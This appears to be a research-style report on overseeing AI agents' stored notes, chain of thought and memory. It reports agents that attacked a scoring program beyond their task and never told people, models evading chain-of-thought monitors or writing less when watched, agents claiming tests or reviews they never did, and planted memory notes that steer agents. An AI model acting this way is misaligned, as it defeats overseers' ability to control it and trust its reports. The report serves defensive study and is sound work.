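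The model also chose a main motive for each agent. For about 60% it was to understand or reach the scoring program, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to understand the scoring rather than to steal answers. But they did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful.

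The tags describe what agents wrote in their reasoning, which may differ from what caused their actions. A stronger test would change the circumstances, for example by telling an agent how the scoring worked, and check whether it still joined. The investigators couldn't run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

The messages alone would have been weaker evidence of motive. About 37,000 of them shared information or ideas, and another 19,000 contained questions or requests. They showed what the agents were working on and how they divided the work. But in the transcripts, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, though this rarely stopped them.

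A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none of those agents did so. One reasoned that reporting was not part of its task. Overseers who read notes therefore have to look for problems themselves, because they can't count on the agent to point them out.

### Notes compared with chain of thought

The investigators' evidence about motive came from chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces before it answers or uses a tool. For an overseer, chain of thought has some advantages over stored notes. The model writes it just before acting and often includes options it then rejects, whereas a note contains only what the agent chose to keep, and the agent may write it long after the decision.

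Chain of thought also used to be much harder for a model to control. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* described a study in which researchers told models how to write, for example to avoid a certain word. Depending on the model, they followed these instructions 38–69% of the time in their final output, but most did so less than 10% of the time in their reasoning. One model used a forbidden word, noticed the mistake and then used the word four more times. Notes are ordinary output, so going by these figures, a model could have written a misleading note much more easily than a misleading chain of thought.

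GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, has largely overcome earlier models' difficulty in controlling how they write their reasoning. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, when reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the instructions about how to write it. GPT-5.5 Thinking obeyed only 1.7% of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed 16.1%. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. It carried out some successful attacks in simulations without writing any reasoning, so an overseer could examine only its actions.

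OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview of Astra that Astra-class models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in how far monitors can rely on the reasoning. OpenAI says most of the evidence for evasion comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so the risk may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

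OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to a passage quoted by thezvi. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian article from November, describes an experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed simulated runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the log of actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought.

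One possible explanation is that the reviewer accepted the other model's reasons for its actions, as the reading agents in the July investigation sided with the agents they were reading about. OpenAI hasn't explained the result or published the number of runs. The institute points out that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily required it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. Another company's model might have done better. Exame also mentions other research in which reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

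These experiments did not include stored notes, so they can't show whether notes would help or mislead a reviewer. Notes seem likely to carry the same risk, because an agent also gives reasons for its actions in a well-written progress file. Researchers could test this by having reviewers judge the same runs from the actions alone, the actions with the agent's notes, and the actions with its reasoning.

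OpenAI no longer relies on any one of these texts. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system that looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity, has other models review its reasoning and tool use, and can send an agent to read the whole transcript. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is weak evidence of how well it would detect something new, because OpenAI already knew what had happened. But during a training run in September, the system also flagged a different incident within 15 minutes.

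One advantage of notes over chain of thought is that they go into the next session's input. A user who opens the billing file before session 6 can see the text the next agent will work from, even though the file may not show for certain what the agent did in session 4. If the constraint now reads "avoid unnecessary interface changes", the user can restore the original wording before the agent starts on module 35. The chain of thought from session 4 might help explain how the wording changed, but the agent in session 6 won't see it.

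## How notes can be checked and repaired

Suppose the billing agent writes "module 17 converted and tested" in the plan file in session 3, but module 17 doesn't work. The agent may never have run the tests. The module may have passed its tests and then broken when the agent edited a function it shares with other modules. Or the tests may have passed because they don't cover the faulty part. A safeguard that catches one of these cases can miss the other two, and some safeguards only help after something has visibly failed.

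### Where errors enter long runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly on questions that require research. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error that caused the failure began and which safeguards could have reached it.

In the main set of 88 runs, errors began at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 71 of the 95 runs, they first affected the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed. About a quarter of the errors were fabrications, including checks that agents claimed but never performed. The paper also cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose that they had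 skipped files.

In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents almost never acted on it. When they responded to a problem, they usually made a new plan or tried again, and none of the 34 responses fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief.

| Safeguard | Failed runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct remedy |
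|---|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% | 11 |
| Acceptance criteria and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Provenance for stored facts | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |

These figures are Claude's judgements about what might have helped. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. Every run in the sample had failed, so the study can't show how often a safeguard would interrupt work that was going well. As a partial check, the researchers compared Claude's starting points with the decisive mistakes that people had marked in the 88 runs. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases, though they mark slightly different things.

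### Deciding in advance what counts as done

A plan has to change as the agent learns more, but an agent that can also change the definition of success could make an unfinished job look finished. Wang, Wen and colleagues propose a task contract that stays fixed while the plan changes. It contains the intended outcome, what the agent should not attempt, the evidence required, the limits on the work and who has authority over what. For the billing program, it might read:

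```
TASK CONTRACT (the agent can read this file but not edit it)

OUTCOME    All 40 modules run under Python 3.
EVIDENCE   Each module's existing tests pass on the final code.
           Every public function has the same name, inputs
           and outputs as in the Python 2 version.
NOT WANTED New features or renamed functions.
LIMITS     Six sessions. No changes to the existing tests.
AUTHORITY  Only the user may change this contract.
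```

The agent can still choose to convert module 19 before module 16, but it isn't allowed to delete a failing test or decide that "tested" means the module starts without an error. Anthropic's feature list provides some of this protection by including testing steps for each feature, but its agents can edit the file.

Every agent also needs to receive the contract in its original wording. In 10 of the 95 failed runs, the manager of a team of agents passed on a garbled task description or a different one, so the team never worked on the real question. In four runs, which may overlap with these ten, the brief itself was defective. Locking such a brief would preserve the mistake, so the user must be able to correct the contract.

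The contract defines what the entry for module 17 should mean, but someone or something still has to apply it. If that doesn't happen until session 6, the agent may spend two more sessions building on a broken module.

### Confirming an entry before storing it

The harness can prevent the simplest kind of false entry by running the tests itself. When the agent asks to mark module 17 as tested, the harness runs the module's tests and stores the entry only if they pass.

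Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a similar system, LongHorizon-Harness. It stores the state of the task outside the model's context, updates it with facts confirmed in the environment, and reportedly improves results on command-line and desktop tasks. They warn that this stored state can become contaminated, so the system checks the environment before each planning decision, despite the overhead. Without such checks, the agent would treat a false entry for module 17 as an established fact whenever it made a new plan.

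A success message doesn't always show that a command did what was intended. In some of the failed runs, an agent gave a tool a placeholder, such as a path named "path_to_local_copy", and the tool still reported success. The billing harness should therefore confirm that the expected tests ran on module 17, since a command that finds no tests may finish without an error.

A correct test result can also go out of date. If the agent edits a shared function in session 4, the result from session 3 no longer applies to the current code. The harness should record which version of the code it tested and treat the entry as unconfirmed once any code the module relies on changes.

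The environment can only confirm what the harness is able to observe. A test may show that get_total returns the right sum for one customer, but not that it works for a customer with no invoices. A second check could help, provided that it doesn't miss the same faults as the first. The chance that a false entry gets past both checks is:

```
chance both miss = chance first misses
                 × chance second misses, given that the first missed
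```

A second check adds very little if it misses most of the same false entries as the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of false entries. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of false entries will get past both. If the second check misses 80% of the entries that got past the first, 8% will. A reviewing model that reads only the plan file is likely to accept the same unsupported claims as the next agent would. It would do better if it also read the test output and the code.

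### Recording where a note came from

Provenance helps with notes that the harness can't confirm immediately, and with those that may need checking again. For a stored fact, Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend recording the version of the source, the time of the observation, how certain it is and which later conclusions depend on it. Ding and colleagues also include the transformation that produced the note, such as a summary of an earlier record. With these fields, the entry for module 17 might look like this:

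```
CLAIM        Module 17 converted and tested
WRITER       Billing agent, session 3
TIME         12 March, 15:40
SOURCE       None given
CODE VERSION None given
HOW MADE     Written directly, not summarised from another note
CERTAINTY    Agent's claim, not confirmed
USED IN      Plan for module 22, session 4
```

The missing source is a warning that the original one-line entry lacked. A harness could also refuse any claim without a source. The study of failed runs rated provenance as the most direct remedy more often than any other safeguard, mainly because such a rule would have rejected fabricated facts.

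But the harness has to fill in the source and code version from its own logs. If the agent fills them in, it could invent a test run as easily as it invented the result. The rule could also discard useful suspicions, such as the note that module 19 "probably relies on" text dates. Storing these as "not checked" would preserve the warning, as long as later summaries keep the label. If a summary changed the label to "verified", the note would be more dangerous than no note.

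Auditing and rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad note, both depend on links between a note, its source and the work that used it. An auditor follows the links backwards to find out why the agent believed module 17 was finished, and a repair system follows them forwards to find the work that relied on that note. If the harness saved no links, neither auditing nor rollback can be done reliably, and compaction may have removed the evidence needed to reconstruct the links. Ding and colleagues list preserving provenance and being able to trace a rollback among five properties that a system with lasting memory should maintain. In the 435 works they reviewed, they found more attention to accumulating and retrieving stored information than to controlling or repairing it, and they call rollback the rarest capability.

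### Finding the note behind a failure

Suppose that invoices fail in session 5. The agent has read 20 notes, and nobody knows which one misled it. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, propose removing one note at a time and running the agent again. Their system is unrelated to the test of almost the same name by Ma and colleagues, which measured how much agents had recorded about their users. For each note, it calculates:

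```
influence = harm in the original run − harm in the run without the note
```

The tests scored harm as either 1 or 0, so a note's influence on a failure is 1 if removing the note makes the failure disappear and 0 if the failure remains. The system adds up each note's influence over all the observed failures. It also looks for notes that contradict others on similar subjects. It combines the two signals, giving influence 60% of the weight, and removes the notes with the highest combined scores.

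This was tested only on hostile notes, which a simulated attacker got the agent to store through ordinary conversation. In one test, the notes made the agent give the wrong answer label whenever a question contained the word "food". In another, they made a shopping agent buy a particular brand's product when asked for a toothbrush. With GPT-4o, removing the suspicious notes cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% in the first test and from 83.3% to 0% in the second. Deleting the same number of notes at random did not help.

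The perfect scores depended on combining the signals in the right proportion. When influence had 40% or 80% of the weight instead of 60%, between 29% and 36% of attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded. The method also stopped working when too many notes were planted. In the question-answering test, no attacks on GPT-4o succeeded after the clean-up when 20% of the notes were planted, but 60% succeeded when 25% were. The researchers explain that planted notes start to support one another, so removing one leaves others that cause the same failure.

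An ordinary error that has spread into several notes could hide in the same way. If session 4 added "modules 15–20 all tested", deleting the entry for module 17 might change nothing. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of MemAudit on a wider range of faults, such as outdated notes and faulty summaries. The adapted version removed only 31% of the faulty notes, though it kept 98% of the sound ones. The adaptation may partly explain the low removal rate, but the result is a reason not to expect the results on planted notes to carry over to ordinary mistakes.

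The search also takes a lot of computation. For one failure and 20 notes, the agent has to run 20 more times. That may be acceptable for a short question, but if the relevant part of a coding session takes an hour, the search takes 20 hours of agent time.

### Undoing what followed from a false note

Deleting the entry for module 17 doesn't correct a plan that already relies on it. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore developed a repair method that starts after someone has identified the false note. It has five steps:

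1. Use the logs to link each note to the claims, plans, actions and later notes that relied on it.
2. Follow the links forward from the false note and mark everything they reach.
3. Keep any marked item that also has support from elsewhere.
4. Delete the false note, deactivate later notes that repeat its false content without other support, and stop using unsupported claims and plans.
5. Rerun the affected steps that are needed for a new answer.

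Suppose that in session 4 the agent relied on the false entry and made module 22 call a new date function in module 17. It then noted that dates were "finished in modules 17 and 22". The links lead from the false entry to the plan for module 22, the changed code and the new note. They do not lead to module 21, which the agent converted in the same session without using module 17. The method does not treat work as affected merely because it came after the false entry.

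The third step can keep an item that is partly false, because one independent source is enough to keep it, even if that source supports only part of the content. The new note might be kept because module 22 has a passing test, even though its claim about module 17 is false.

The main test used 150 cases in which an agent with shopping, travel or customer-support tools had given a wrong answer because of a faulty note. The researchers ran every method on GPT-4o and specified which notes were faulty. They counted a case as recovered if the agent then gave the right answer. To test for recurrence, they loaded the repaired notes into a fresh system and asked the same question again. The last column combines the two results as a share of all 150 cases.

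| Repair | Recovered | Failed again, among recovered cases | Sound notes kept | Model calls per case | Recovered and stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all notes | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | 33% |
| Delete every note the agent had read | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | 19% |
| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | 68% |
| Follow the links, rerun selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | 63% |
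| Follow the links, rerun nearly everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | 78% |

The selective method was best at correcting the immediate answer and needed about 40% fewer model calls than the judge. But more of its repairs failed on the second attempt, so the judge produced slightly more lasting repairs. Rerunning nearly everything produced the most lasting repairs but took about four times as much compute as the selective method. Outdated notes were the hardest to repair selectively, and 78.1% of the recovered cases failed again.

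The test provides little evidence about cleaning up notes that an agent derived from a false one. The method found other support for 141 of the 143 such candidates, and it deactivated none of the 143. The measured benefit came mainly from deleting the known faults and rerunning the steps that had produced them.

A second test used 50 cases adapted from another benchmark, most of which had several faulty notes. The selective method recovered 68% of the cases, compared with 54% for the next best method. Each result in both tests comes from a single run, and all the main results use an old model.

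Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's state is simpler, but it often restores the cause of the failure too. In the study of failed runs, this would have been enough in 35 of the 95 cases. In another 56, the fault was in a plan, the original brief or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have failed the same way again. Restoring the billing project to the end of session 2 would also discard sound work on the modules converted since then.

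Neither approach can reverse an effect outside the agent's control. If the agent has used module 17 to email incorrect invoices, repairing its notes won't recall those emails, and rerunning the step could send the invoices again. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents that simply retried an action after losing its confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

A simple model in the same paper, using invented numbers, shows why repair could still be worthwhile. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, only about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing permanently. If each step also has a 25% chance of repairing an existing error, about 60% do. In the model, an agent doesn't need to avoid every error if it can correct most of them before they cause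 lasting damage.

### Letting people review and edit the notes

Developers can correct a shared notes file directly, but they may not know what it contains. In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers and found that 11 rarely read their configuration files in full and couldn't tell which rules the agent followed. Most checked an agent's memory only after something had gone wrong.

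The researchers then built MemoSync, which stores proposed notes only after the developer approves them. Before each turn, it shows which notes the agent will use and lets the developer change the selection. The agent cites notes as it works, and a separate model call later checks whether the agent followed them.

A study with 132 participants compared three ways of managing notes, with 44 people in each group. Everyone used the same coding agent, Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Flash, to build an apartment-rental website and a car-rental website over two sessions each. In the automatic group, the agent updated its own notes, and participants could read a summary and ask for changes. In the shared-file group, both the agent and the participant could edit a plain text file. The third group used MemoSync.

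| Average result | Automatic | Shared file | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 47.7% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Participants' accuracy about what the agent had stored | 87.1% | 76.2% | 93.6% |
| Match between stored text and what participants wanted | 77.6% | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Times a participant inspected the notes | 7.3 | 8.7 | 70.3 |
| Times a participant approved or changed something | Under 1 | Under 1 | 25.3 |

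MemoSync's two advantages in task score were both statistically significant. Participants with a shared file could open all of it at any time, yet they had the least accurate idea of what the agent had stored. The researchers think these participants lost track as the file grew. In a one-week trial with nine developers, one developer's file had more than 2,000 lines and was almost impossible to review in full.

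The accuracy measure may, however, partly reflect participants' trust in the system. Participants saw each stored note and rated how completely the agent remembered it. Every note shown was in storage, so the correct rating was always 5 out of 5, and people who had just approved a note might give a high rating out of general confidence. The attention checks would exclude people who gave high ratings without reading, but not people who were simply confident.

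It is also unclear how much of the improvement in task scores came from human review. MemoSync's users were ahead in the first session, before they had accumulated many notes. The system also selected relevant notes and checked the agent's work, either of which could have raised scores. When the researchers ran the agent without stored notes to measure the tasks' difficulty, it scored about 50%, close to the automatic and shared-file groups. This suggests that keeping notes did little to improve those two groups' scores, although the run without notes was not a fourth group in the experiment.

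Users of MemoSync took many extra actions but reported no greater workload, and the study detected no difference in working time. The developers in the week-long trial still wanted fewer confirmations. Some asked the system to proceed without approval when an instruction was simple or a preference was clear.

A developer can also approve a note without verifying it. They might accept a false entry such as "module 17 converted and tested" because it sounds routine. MemoSync might not ask about this entry, because it prioritizes preferences, constraints and lessons over records of completed steps. It later checks whether the agent followed its notes, so an agent that trusted the false entry would pass.

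### What would catch the entry for module 17

Whether a safeguard works depends on why the module is broken.

| Safeguard | Agent never ran the tests | Later edit broke the module | Tests don't cover the fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task contract | Only when someone applies it | Only when someone applies it to the final code | Yes, if it requires a check that covers the fault | The user's time before work starts |
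| Tests run by the harness before storing | Yes | No, unless the harness reruns them | No | Extra test runs |
| Provenance from the harness's logs | Yes, there is no test result to link to | Yes, if the harness compares code versions | No | Logging, and useful notes rejected for lack of a source |
| Removing notes one at a time | Possibly, after a visible failure | Possibly, after a visible failure | Possibly, after a visible failure | One new run per note for each failure |
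| Rollback repair | No, someone must find the entry first | No, someone must find the entry first | No, someone must find the entry first | Repeated work, and perhaps lost notes |
| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer asks for the test result | Yes, if the reviewer checks the current code | Yes, if the reviewer tries the missing case | The reviewer's time |

For the first two cases, the most practical safeguard is to have the harness run the tests and record the code version. Testing each module once takes 40 module test runs. Repeating the tests for every finished module after each conversion would take 1 + 2 + ... + 40 = 820 runs. A compromise is to test each module when the agent finishes it and repeat all the finished modules' tests at the end of each session, for a total of 180 runs. If a later edit made an entry false, the error would then go undetected for at most the rest of that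 session, as long as the tests cover what the edit broke.

The third case needs a new check. The harness could call every public function in the Python 2 and Python 3 versions with the same inputs and compare the results. A person would have to choose inputs that include unusual cases, such as a customer with no invoices, because the note "module 17 converted and tested" would still look correct if the code had a fault that neither the tests nor the comparison covered.
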